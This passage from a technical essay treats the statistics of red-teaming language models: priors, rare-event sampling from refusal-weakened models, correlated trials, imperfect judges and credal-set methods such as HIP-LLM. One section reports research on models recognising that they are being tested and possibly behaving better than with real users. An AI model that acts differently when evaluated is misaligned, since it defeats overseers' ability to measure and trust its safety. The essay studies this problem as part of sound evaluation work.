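Three failures in 50 are consistent with the limits on t, and the two sets of priors give the same range. Twenty-five failures conflict with those limits. The set with fixed s still gives a range less than three percentage points wide, but the other set's range is more than twelve points wide. The lower end of that wider range comes from an assessor who trusts the prior, and the upper end comes from one who mostly abandons it. Both reactions are defensible, so the extra width is justified.

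### More trials or better limits

More trials narrow the range in the running example, but slowly. The lower end, which comes from C, rises from 0.15 after 50 clean trials to 0.33 after 100 and 0.64 after 200.

Evidence about the prior can also narrow the range. In the box set with t from 1% to 10% and s from 2 to 20, the lower probability after 50 clean trials is also 0.15. If good evidence shows that t cannot be above 5%, the lower probability rises to 0.50. With the original limit of 10%, the team would need 149 clean trials to reach 0.50, so the evidence replaces about 99 additional trials. If each trial takes a specialist one day, that would justify several months of work on the records of comparable models. Lowering the limit to 5% without such evidence would narrow the range just as much, but the narrower range would be unjustified.

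### Sampling from a weakened model

A developer can also collect more failures by deliberately weakening the model and correcting for the change. In *importance sampling*, the weakened model generates the replies, and each harmful reply counts as a fraction of a failure. The fraction is the reply's probability under the real model divided by its probability under the weakened one.

Suppose the real model gives a harmful reply to some prompt once in 10,000 times, and the weakened model does so once in 10, with each harmful reply 1,000 times as probable as it is under the real model. Out of 500 replies from the weakened model, about 50 are harmful. Each counts as 0.001 of a failure, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. If the team had sampled 500 replies from the real model instead, it would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

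*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied this to five open models and 313 harmful requests. The researchers weakened each model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal, and limited the change by blending in the original model or switching back to it partway through a reply. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates around 1 in 10,000. If that efficiency holds, 500 samples carry as much information as 5,000 to 10,000 ordinary replies, which would outweigh even A's prior.

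The method needs the model's weights, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts cannot use it. It relies on a judge to recognise harmful replies. It also estimates the failure rate for new replies to one fixed prompt, which differs from the rate a specialist could reach by spending a day looking for a better prompt. The difference can be enormous. When Angell and colleagues asked the model Phi-4 how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated the probability of a harmful reply at 5 in a trillion. For an ordinary rewording of the question, they estimated it at 1.5 in 1,000.

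The weakened model must also be able to produce every kind of failure that the real one can, and in practice it must produce each kind often enough for the team to see it. Suppose the real model fails in two ways, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The weakened model fails in the first way once in 10 replies and in the second only once in a million. With 500 samples, nearly every team will see about 50 failures of the first kind and none of the second, and will report half the true rate. About one team in 2,000 will see a failure of the second kind, which counts as 50 failures and pushes that team's estimate to about 10%. The method is correct on average across all these teams, but almost every team's estimate is too low.

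Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that explains this. If r is the weakened model's failure rate and N is the number of samples, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, is

[(1 − r)/r + D/r] / N.

D measures how unevenly the weakened model amplifies the different kinds of failure. The standard error is 13% of the true rate in the first example, where D is zero, and more than 20 times the true rate in the second, where D is about 25,000. A team can't detect a large D from its own samples, because the failures that make D large are the ones it hasn't seen. Yang and colleagues state that the observed weights cannot certify coverage of unobserved failures.

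They train the weakened model to amplify an event while penalising it for departing too far from the original. They tested this on two small language models, using 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. After training, 128 samples were typically enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, for events between one in a billion and one in ten million on the smaller model. An error of that size would hardly matter against a threshold of 1%. But most of the events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment, chosen because its true probability could be calculated independently, and harmful behaviour may be harder to cover.

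Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the real model instead of the weakened one. They start many replies and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they copy the unfinished replies that seem to be heading towards a failure, drop some of the others, and adjust each reply's weight so that the estimate stays correct on average. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related splitting technique to a model's internal activations.

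Liu and colleagues compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues on the model Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples each. For a request about illegal goods, the estimated failure rate was 0.25% with ordinary sampling, 0.57% with Angell's method and 0.31% with the new one. In a separate test on short stories, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a failure after sampling and reused the old samples. Angell's method then underestimated the rate by 58%, because its weakened model had been targeted at the narrower definition, while the best versions of the new method were within about 2%. However, for an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the spread between runs of the new method was larger than the estimate, so a single run could be far off.

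### Extrapolating from a weakened model

A team can also extrapolate from a trend instead of reweighting individual replies. It blends the real model with a weakened version in several proportions, measures the failure rate of the blends that fail often, and extends the trend to the real model alone. If the failure rate is 40% when the real model makes up 40% of the blend, 4% at 60%, and 0.4% at 80%, a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives 0.04% for the real model.

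In 2026 tests on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the logarithm of the rate did follow a roughly straight line once the rate was below one half. The method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to separate prompts that produced a harmful reply at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never did. Separating prompts this way is easier than measuring the rate.

Extrapolation assumes the line stays straight beyond the measurements. It also assumes the weakened model fails in the same ways as the real one. Suppose the real model has a second kind of failure that occurs at a rate of 0.1% regardless of weakening. The measured rates become 40.1%, 4.1% and 0.5%, which still look like a straight line. Extending that line gives 0.05%, but the true rate is 0.14%.

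An estimate from fixed prompts supports a floor for the red team's θ, as results from a weaker attack tool do. If one in 10,000 replies to a standard list of requests fails, the assessor has evidence that θ is at least 0.01%, but little reason to lower C's estimate, which depends on what a skilled attacker might find.

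## Doubt about the trials themselves

The range from 0.15 to above 0.9999 comes from varying the prior, while assessors A, B and C all use the same likelihood, (1 − θ)⁵⁰. That formula assumes that the red team ran 50 independent trials and that the judge scored every transcript correctly. Applying the answer to real use also assumes that the attacks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way outside a test. If one of these assumptions is false, all three assessors are wrong and the range does not show it, just as varying the priors in the detonator example did not show how much the choice of curve mattered.

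### What counts as one trial

Under Kaur's rule, one expert's adaptive series of probes counts as a single trial, which can make the sample much smaller. Suppose the 50 trials were really 50 prompts from five sessions, and in each session a specialist adapted every prompt to the previous reply. The test then has only five trials, and the likelihood is (1 − θ)⁵. The 95% confidence bound rises from 5.8% to 45%, and B's probability that the model is acceptable falls from 0.40 to 0.06. A sixth trial would require a new session with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

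θ also becomes a rate per session instead of per prompt. If each prompt had an independent 1% chance of success, a session of ten prompts would succeed 9.6% of the time. A threshold of 1% per session is therefore much stricter than 1% per prompt, and the developer has to state which one it means.

The failure rate per prompt is easily confused with the failure rate per response. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts, or 1.2% (exact 95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and Kaur points out that the card does not report how many of those were harmful. If a prompt counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. An ordinary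 user, who sees one response, needs the rate per response, while the rate per prompt is closer to what matters for an attacker who can keep retrying.

### Trials that share a cause

Responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, and so do prompts written from the same template. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of trials in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same cluster. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In Kaur's example, clusters of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of trials. If the red team's 50 trials came from two templates with the same correlation, they would be equivalent to about 15 independent trials.

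Kaur calls putting this smaller number into the usual likelihood a first-order heuristic, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own failure rate drawn from a Beta distribution with mean θ. With two clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the probability of a clean result under this model is 0.78 at a failure rate of 1%, compared with 0.61 for independent trials. At a failure rate of 10%, it is 0.08 instead of 0.005, so a clean result no longer comes close to ruling that rate out. The confidence bound doubles to about 12%. The heuristic gives 18%, which is too pessimistic here.

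These calculations need a value for ρ, but an assessor may simply be unsure whether the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, build that doubt into conservative Bayesian inference. They use a model in which λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. The likelihood of n clean trials is then

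(1 − θ) × [1 − (1 − λ)θ/(1 − θ)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ equals θ, the likelihood reduces to the usual (1 − θ)ⁿ. When λ is 1, every trial repeats the outcome of the first, so the likelihood is 1 − θ however many trials the team runs.

Salako and Zhao considered three assessors of a safety system that should fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Each had a complete prior for the failure rate and gave a 5% probability to positive dependence between tests. As clean tests accumulated, the worst-case probability that the system met the requirement at first stayed close to the figure for independent tests. It then rose more slowly, peaked and fell towards zero. A similar doubt about negative dependence, where failures and successes tend to alternate, made no visible difference.

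The assessor who gives a probability of 0.8 to a failure rate of at most 0.1% faces the same problem. Suppose this assessor also gives a 5% probability to positive dependence between trials. In the worst case, the whole 5% is assigned to the possibility that the model fails just over 1% of the time and every trial repeats the result of the first.

| Clean trials | Lower probability that θ is at most 1%, if trials are certainly independent | With 5% doubt about independence |
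|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 173 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 330 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.86 |
| 3,000 | about 1 | 0.45 |

With the doubt included, no number of clean trials raises the lower probability to 0.95. After 3,000 of them, even a model that fails 0.1% of the time should have failed about three times, so a flaw in the testing becomes the better explanation. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may be too easy or that the scoring procedure may miss failures. For 50 trials, though, the doubt reduces the lower probability by only 0.02. Strong clustering that a small red team could have noticed is a bigger problem for it than a slight general doubt about the trials.

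Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), reports that an assessor who starts with too little confidence should not do such testing, because favourable results will eventually lower that confidence. In some scenarios, a few failures leave the assessor more confident than none would. One reason is that an isolated failure shows that outcomes can change from one trial to the next, which is evidence against the theory that every trial simply repeats the first outcome. Each further failure still greatly increases the testing required.

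### From the test to real use

A clean result limits the failure rate for attacks like those in the test. Without an assumption linking the test to deployment, it places no limit on the failure rate in deployment, because all the failures could come from common user requests that the test almost never includes. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. However, those queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

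One simple way to link the test to deployment is to assume that no kind of attack is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test. The failure rate in deployment is then at most w times the rate in the test. With w = 3, the 5.8% bound becomes 17%, and a team needs 898 clean trials instead of 299 to bring the bound down to 1%. If the test leaves out a kind of attack that occurs in deployment, no finite w is large enough.

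Even a representative test may not have turned up every kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper bound on the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure not yet seen. After a clean result, any failure would be new, so this probability equals θ. The two differ once failures appear and the developer fixes them one by one. The problem goes back to I. J. Good, who in 1953 estimated the chance of meeting a new species as the share of observations that belong to species seen exactly once.

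The new bound remains valid if the developer checks it after every session and stops as soon as it is low enough. Li and colleagues tried it on real sessions with coding agents, which they had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. Bringing the 95% bound on unseen kinds below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, whereas 29 clean trials are enough to do the same for the bound on θ. The method can handle a test whose mix of tasks differs from deployment, but only if the developer knows the ratio between the two and the ratio has an upper limit. It can also use an automated judge, provided that every true failure has some chance of being checked by a human. Having humans check a random sample cut the human labels to 896 but raised the sessions to 8,943.

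For agents that carry out long tasks, a clean result also depends on what happens after a failure. Evaluators often divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalyse a published record of four milestones with ten runs each. Every run failed, which is a clean record for safety. At 97.5% confidence, the record is compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone, or about a 1 in 16,600 chance of passing all four in a row.

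If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, this record implies that the probability of completing the task stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports this bound for only 10 attempts.

Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this assumption, and a shared cause can make it false. Suppose an agent has some hidden ability with probability 5%, and passes each of two milestones exactly when it has that ability. It then passes both with probability 5%, but multiplying the two rates gives 0.25%.

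### A judge that misses failures

If the team rechecks every transcript that the judge flags, it removes false alarms but leaves missed failures among the clean results. If the judge catches a share s of true failures, each trial adds a failure to the record with probability sθ, and the likelihood of a clean record is (1 − sθ)⁵⁰. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general conversion for a judge that also raises false alarms. A true failure rate of α appears in the record as FPR + (TPR − FPR)α, where TPR is the share of true failures that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless replies it flags.

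A judge that catches half of all failures doubles the confidence bound to 11.6%, and the team needs 598 clean trials instead of 299 to reach the threshold. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only an agent's final result caught 34% of the cases where the agent had chosen the wrong tool or invented a tool input. Language-model judges that read every step caught 94% to 100%. With s = 0.34, the bound is 17% and B's probability that the model is acceptable falls from 0.40 to 0.16. These results worsen as the miss rate rises, whereas under the near-ignorance model any nonzero miss rate prevents learning.

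The share s is hard to measure after a clean result. Feng and colleagues estimate it from human-labelled examples, and their estimate depends on how many of those are true failures. A red team that has seen no failures has to use failures from other models. But Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show that a judge's error rates on one agent need not hold for another, because the judge may do worse on longer runs or on different kinds of failure. They cite an analysis in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third, but 18% to 48% among the longest. Those figures concern successes, but a judge's ability to notice failures could vary just as much.

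Ameur and colleagues report a range when human labels do not cover some kinds of run. In one example, such runs make up 20% of the total, and the agent's success rate could be between 0.445 and 0.645. The true value is 0.525, while extrapolating from shorter runs gives 0.431. If there is money for human checks, they recommend checking a random sample instead, because its validity depends only on how the evaluator draws it. A team with 50 transcripts can have specialists read them all. For larger tests, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates failure rates from limits on the judge's error rates, which helps most when human labels are scarce.

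Evaluators can also test how much their conclusions depend on their assumptions about the judge. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) ranked models on five benchmarks under different priors about the judges. Varying the judges' assumed accuracy barely changed the rankings. When that accuracy was allowed to differ from model to model, the new rankings still had correlations above 0.95 with the old ones on three benchmarks, but the correlation fell to 0.77 on MMLU Pro and 0.86 on Omni-MATH. Intervals that ignored uncertainty about the judges were too narrow. On one benchmark, standard bootstrap intervals contained a model's true rank 56% of the time, compared with 89% for intervals that included this uncertainty. These results offer little reassurance to a red team that has to meet a fixed threshold, because judging errors that affect every model alike can leave a ranking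 unchanged while still distorting the failure rates.

### A model that recognises the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, and there is good evidence that models can often tell. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of any of the six models studied. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results in which frontier models, when asked, sorted transcripts into tests and real use with accuracy well above chance.

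It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. According to the same survey of results, models that say they suspect a test often behave more safely, but the effects of experimentally strengthening or weakening the suspicion have varied in size and direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which voicing suspicion made little difference, and mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might even behave worse if it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

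Even a small chance that the model recognises the test weakens the evidence from a clean result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model recognises the whole test and behaves perfectly throughout. The likelihood of 50 clean trials is then 0.95 × (1 − θ)⁵⁰ + 0.05, which is above 0.05 for every failure rate θ below 100%. The 95% confidence bound is therefore 100%, however many clean trials there are. B's probability that the model is acceptable is 0.12 after 50 clean trials and only 0.05 after 500, because B expected a high failure rate and so increasingly suspects that the model has recognised the test. A's probability stays above 0.9999.

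Red teams can run the same attacks on a *positive control*, a model known to have the weakness, to check that their attacks and judge would detect it. Kaur notes that this check makes the new model's clean result look stronger than it is if the new model recognises the test and the control does not.

### Adding a set of likelihoods

Nobody knows the exact chance of recognition or share of failures that a judge misses, so the analyst can allow a set of likelihoods as well as a set of priors. *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (Caprio, Sale and colleagues, 2023) extends Bayes' theorem to this case. To find the lowest probability that the model is acceptable, the analyst uses the lowest likelihood in the set for every failure rate up to 1% and the highest likelihood for every rate above it. Doing the opposite gives the highest probability.

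Suppose the judge catches between 50% and 100% of failures. The lowest likelihood of a clean result is then (1 − θ)⁵⁰, from a perfect judge, and the highest is (1 − 0.5θ)⁵⁰. For a prior density π, the lower posterior probability is

Suppose 50 trials record no failures, but the trials may miss some. If the true failure rate is θ, each trial records a failure with a probability between 0.5θ and θ, and the proportion missed may vary with θ. For a given prior π(θ), the lowest posterior probability that θ is at most 1% is then ∫ (1 − θ)⁵⁰ π(θ) dθ over θ up to 1%, divided by the same integral plus ∫ (1 − 0.5θ)⁵⁰ π(θ) dθ over θ above 1%.

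| Assessor | 50 clean trials, perfect judge | 50 clean trials, judge catches 50% to 100% (lowest value) | 500 clean trials, perfect judge | 500 clean trials, judge catches 50% to 100% (lowest value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | about 1 | above 0.9999 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.51 |

After 50 clean trials, doubt about the judge lowers the bottom of an already wide range from 0.15 to 0.06. After 500, it lowers the bottom by more, from 0.97 to 0.51. If the range covered only the different priors, it would run from 0.97 to about 1, and the assessors would seem to agree and the matter to be settled. The extra trials reduced the disagreement about the prior, but they did not show how many failures the judge was missing.

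In this worst case, the judge is perfect on acceptable models but misses half the failures of unacceptable ones. That is possible, since a model with subtler failures could both fail more often and have a larger share of its failures missed. An analyst who thinks the judge's accuracy is unrelated to the model's failure rate can require s to be the same at all rates. The lowest values of C are then 0.07 after 50 clean trials and 0.75 after 500.

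The set can also cover doubts that are harder to describe. *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features* (Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues, 2026) combines an ε-contaminated prior with a likelihood contaminated in the same way, by a share η. A likelihood that includes the 5% chance of recognition is one member of such a set with η = 0.05. The paper applies the method to regression, where moderate doubt about both the prior and the likelihood has roughly the same effect as adding doubt directly to the final prediction.

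Limits on the likelihood need evidence, as limits on the prior do, and that evidence can help more than extra trials. If human checks showed that the judge catches at least 90% of failures, C's lowest value after 500 clean trials would rise from 0.51 to 0.94. With the original lower limit of 50% on the judge's catch rate, the team would need nearly 1,200 clean trials to reach 0.94.

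## How language-model evaluations treat the prior now

To calculate any of these ranges, an outside reader needs to know at least how many trials the red team ran and how many ended in failure. Developers have often left out one of these numbers. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models, dated from 2023 to May 2025: OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's on Claude 2, Claude 3 and Claude 4, Google's on Gemini and Gemini 1.5, and Meta's on Llama 2 and Llama 3. Only one yes-or-no harm rate in the nine documents came with exact numbers of both failures and trials, presumably Claude 2's four prompts out of 328. None of the documents gave the information about correlation between trials that a reader would need to interpret such a rate. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and reports published after May 2025 may do better.

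The number of trials matters most when testers see no failures. That result could come from 20 trials or from 500. Assessor B's probability that the model is acceptable would be 0.19 after 20 trials and 0.99 after 500.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and from NIST, the American standards agency. The guidelines recommend reporting confidence intervals and correcting for the mistakes of automated judges, but they don't recommend methods for small samples. Since a confidence interval uses no prior, an evaluator can follow this advice without considering which prior a reader might hold. In practice, only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

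Kaur's proposed reporting template includes a prior, stated as odds between two hypotheses. Suppose the hypotheses are failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. If releasing a bad model does 100 times as much harm as delaying a good one, and the prior odds are even, the team needs 915 clean trials before release. An assessor who starts with a probability of 0.9 for the higher rate needs 1,351, and one who starts with 0.1 needs 478. The template has room for only one set of odds, so assessors who disagree would have to fill it in more than once.

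### Error bars without a prior

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a report from Anthropic, recommends standard errors based on the normal approximation, with a correction for correlation between questions that share a text or a template. These methods use no prior and work well on benchmarks with thousands of questions.

When a test finds no failures, Miller's correction still leaves the standard error at zero. The formula that Bowyer and colleagues give for the correction takes each result's difference from the average, multiplies pairs of these differences, and adds up the products. If every result is the same, all the differences are zero, and so is the corrected standard error. A team that ran 50 near-copies of one prompt and saw no failures would therefore get an error bar of zero width.

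Other confidence intervals avoid this. Arawjo simulated many methods on samples of 15 to 100 and recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate. For 50 clean trials, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 7.1%. Its upper end is higher than the 5.8% bound mainly because the interval is two-sided.

Arawjo's software, evalstats, selects a method to suit the data and reports nothing for samples smaller than 15. For some data, such as differences between paired ratings on a five-point scale, the method is Bayesian, but evalstats still labels the result a confidence interval, a simplification that Arawjo acknowledges. A user who relies on the label will not know that the interval depends on a prior.

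### The uniform prior as a default

For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which is B's prior. They want the error bars to reflect the benchmark results alone, and they note that people often regard more informative priors as arbitrary.

Their evidence comes from simulations in which they drew 100 success rates at random and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sample sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Bayesian intervals had coverage close to their nominal levels at every sample size.

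This comparison favours the uniform prior, because the simulated rates came from a uniform distribution. When the prior matches the distribution that produced the rates, a 95% credible interval contains the true rate exactly 95% of the time, on average. The experiment is therefore a good test of the normal approximation but a weak test of the prior, since nobody expects the failure rates of well-defended models to be spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

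Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that were expected to do well or badly, but kept the uniform prior in the analysis. The Bayesian intervals generally contained the true rate at least as often as the normal approximation did, though the normal approximation is a weak comparison for rare failures. Their published code leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end, so after 50 clean trials the interval runs from 0.05% to 7.0%. Any failures would move it upwards, so with 50 trials the interval never contains a true failure rate of 0.01%.

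If the tested models' failure rates were distributed according to A's prior, the uniform-prior interval would contain the true rate about 57% of the time. The normal approximation's interval would contain it about 5% of the time, because about 95% of the tests would be clean and would give an interval of zero width. The team can fix the uniform-prior interval's low coverage by excluding the whole 5% of posterior probability from the top, which gives an interval from 0 to 5.7%. The highest-density interval, which Bowyer and colleagues tried as an alternative, does this automatically after a clean result.

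Unlike a credal-set analysis, their check varies the models and keeps the prior fixed, so it measures how often an analyst like B would be wrong. It doesn't show what A or C should conclude from the result they have.

Their Bayesian model needs a second prior when prompts come in groups, to describe how similar the prompts in a group are. The prior they use implies an average correlation of about 0.6 between two prompts in the same group, compared with 0.1 in Kaur's example. A clean result can't show that 0.6 is too high, because strong correlation makes clean results more likely.

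### A separate prior for every prompt

Some methods give each prompt its own failure rate and its own prior. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) do this to rank models on hard benchmarks. They want to replace Pass@k, a common measure of whether at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds. Their method runs each question several times, starts from a uniform prior for each and averages the posterior means. They prove that this always gives the same ranking as the plain average score, so the prior does no harm when the aim is to find the better model.

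The prior badly distorts the estimate if someone uses the same calculation for a rare failure rate. Suppose the red team's 50 trials were single attempts with 50 different prompts, and none produced a failure. Each prompt's uniform prior becomes a Beta(1, 2) posterior with a mean of one third. The method would therefore estimate an average failure rate of about 33% over all 50 prompts, with a standard deviation of only 3.3 percentage points. B, who applied one uniform prior to one shared rate, estimated 1.9%.

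The two answers differ because a uniform prior for each prompt is not a uniform prior for the average. The average of 50 independent uniform quantities is almost certain to lie between 35% and 65%, so this apparently neutral choice amounts to a very confident belief that about half of all attacks succeed. Repeating each prompt weakens the prior's influence only slowly. Hariri and colleagues' simulations used 30 questions and up to 80 runs of each. Even if all 2,400 runs produced no failures, the estimated failure rate would be 1.2%, above the red team's threshold.

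Hariri and colleagues allow the analyst to build a prior from an earlier version of the model, as A might. They tested this on eight simulated models whose success rates changed a little in an update. The update altered the true ranking in about 86% of the simulations. Results from the old versions improved the estimated ranking when there were few new runs, but a prior that included 16 old runs of each question eventually made the ranking worse than a uniform prior did. They leave practical rules for choosing the number of old runs to future work. The test examines the prior's influence only on the order of the models.

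*Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also gives each prompt an independent Beta prior. It applies this method to refusals of harmful requests and to pairwise preferences between two models on open-ended dialogues. An auditor may care mainly about the separate rates, for example to count the prompts whose failure rates exceed a given level. The estimated count can depend almost entirely on the prior. Suppose each of 100 harmful prompts gets five replies, all harmless. With a uniform prior for each prompt, the auditor should expect 94 of the 100 to have failure rates above 1%, but with A's prior for each, the expected number is practically zero.

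Longjohn and colleagues also use the posterior to choose which prompt to sample next, which can save money when each reply has a cost. When the auditor has few replies, the prior therefore influences both which data the auditor collects and how the auditor interprets them.

A *hierarchical* model avoids having many unrelated priors by assuming that the separate rates come from a common distribution, which the data help to estimate. Estimates for groups of prompts with few trials then draw on data from the other groups. HiBayES (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from AISI, applies this idea to language models. According to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), HiBayES uses uniform priors and gives a single posterior. The paper's own method, HIP-LLM, builds on the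 same hierarchy but replaces the single prior with a credal set.

| Method | Default prior | Treatment of other priors |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | None | None needed |
| Bowyer and colleagues | Uniform, for one overall rate | Keep the uniform prior and try it on other kinds of model |
| Hariri and colleagues | Uniform, for each question | Option to add earlier runs, with the effect on rankings tested |
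| Longjohn and colleagues | A Beta prior for each prompt | Analyst can change each prior's parameters |
| HiBayES | Uniform, within a hierarchy | One posterior from one prior |
| HIP-LLM | A box of priors, within a hierarchy | Lower and upper values over the box |

### How HIP-LLM defines reliability

Following a standard definition in software engineering, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks without a failure, under a stated pattern of use. A task can include several related prompts, but each task begins in a new session with no memory of earlier tasks. The failure rate is 1 minus the reliability for a single task.

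Predicting the results of several future attempts can make disagreement about the prior much more visible. After the red team's 50 clean trials, the probability that the next attempt fails ranges from 0.1% for A to 2.9% for C. The probability that the next 10 attempts all pass ranges from 0.76 to 0.99, and for the next 100 it ranges from 0.17 to 0.91.

The pattern of use, which engineers call an *operational profile*, is a probability distribution over the tasks that users bring. HIP-LLM describes it by assigning weights to domains, such as coding and reasoning, and to the subdomains within each, such as basic programming and data science. If a model succeeds on 90% of tasks in one subdomain and 50% in another, and users bring three times as many tasks of the first kind, its success rate for the domain is 80%.

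Results in one subdomain affect the estimates for other subdomains in the same domain, but not for other domains. The argument is that coding in two languages uses shared skills, whereas coding and legal analysis use largely separate ones. An analyst who thinks two domains are related can treat them as subdomains of one larger domain.

### A box one level up

Let φ be the success rate in one subdomain of a domain. HIP-LLM gives φ a Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν) prior, where μ is the domain's expected success rate and ν is the strength of the prior. In the notation of the earlier box of Beta priors, 1 − μ corresponds to t and ν to s. A large ν also means the subdomains are probably alike, so they share more information.

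The analyst gives μ a Beta(a, b) distribution and ν a gamma distribution with shape c, rate d and mean c/d, rather than choosing μ and ν directly. The credal set comes from letting a, b, c and d each vary between limits.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues explain how to turn an opinion into these limits. For an assessor who expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9, and holds this belief about as strongly as 30 to 100 observations would justify, they suggest a from 8 to 18, b from 2 to 4, c from 3 to 10 and d fixed at 0.1. The limits on c and d give an average strength of 30 to 100. But the limits on a and b allow expected success rates from 0.67 (when a = 8 and b = 4) to 0.90, a wider range than the assessor stated.

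The paper's introductory example has a similar mistake in the other direction. A coin lands heads 3 times in 10 flips, and the credal set contains every Beta(α, β) prior with α and β between 1 and 3. The posterior mean is (3 + α)/(10 + α + β), which ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43. The paper's table gives 0.31 to 0.38, which is half as wide. The error affects only this illustration, but it shows how easily an analyst can miss the extreme priors, even in a problem with two parameters.

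### Computing the envelopes

For each setting of a, b, c and d, Bayes' rule gives a posterior for μ and ν. Once μ and ν are fixed, the success rates of the subdomains are independent and have Beta posteriors. The distribution of their weighted sum has no convenient formula, so HIP-LLM uses simulation. It draws 3,000 samples for each setting, combines the subdomain success rates using the usage weights, and estimates the probability that the overall success rate is at most x, for 201 values of x.

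The program repeats this for 160 settings in each domain, and the lowest and highest probabilities at each value of x form an *envelope*. To judge whether the success rate exceeds 80%, a reader can look up the lower and upper probabilities at 80%. The calculation needs few computing resources, with peak memory of about 300 megabytes in the largest reported test, so computing requirements are not a reason to avoid credal sets.

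Because the program tries only 160 settings, the envelope can be narrower than the true range but never wider, apart from random simulation error. This could matter a good deal because the extreme answers often lie at the corners of a box. If the settings are spread uniformly, the chance that any of the 160 falls within a tenth of the box's width of a particular corner in all four directions is less than 2%. Adding the 16 corners to the list would be a simple improvement, but it would not guarantee finding the full range.

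### What the experiments found

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5. For coding they used MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, and DS-1000, a set of data-science problems. For reasoning they used two reading-comprehension sets, BoolQ and RACE-H. They had no data on real use, so they set the usage weights in proportion to dataset size, which gave reasoning a weight of 85%.

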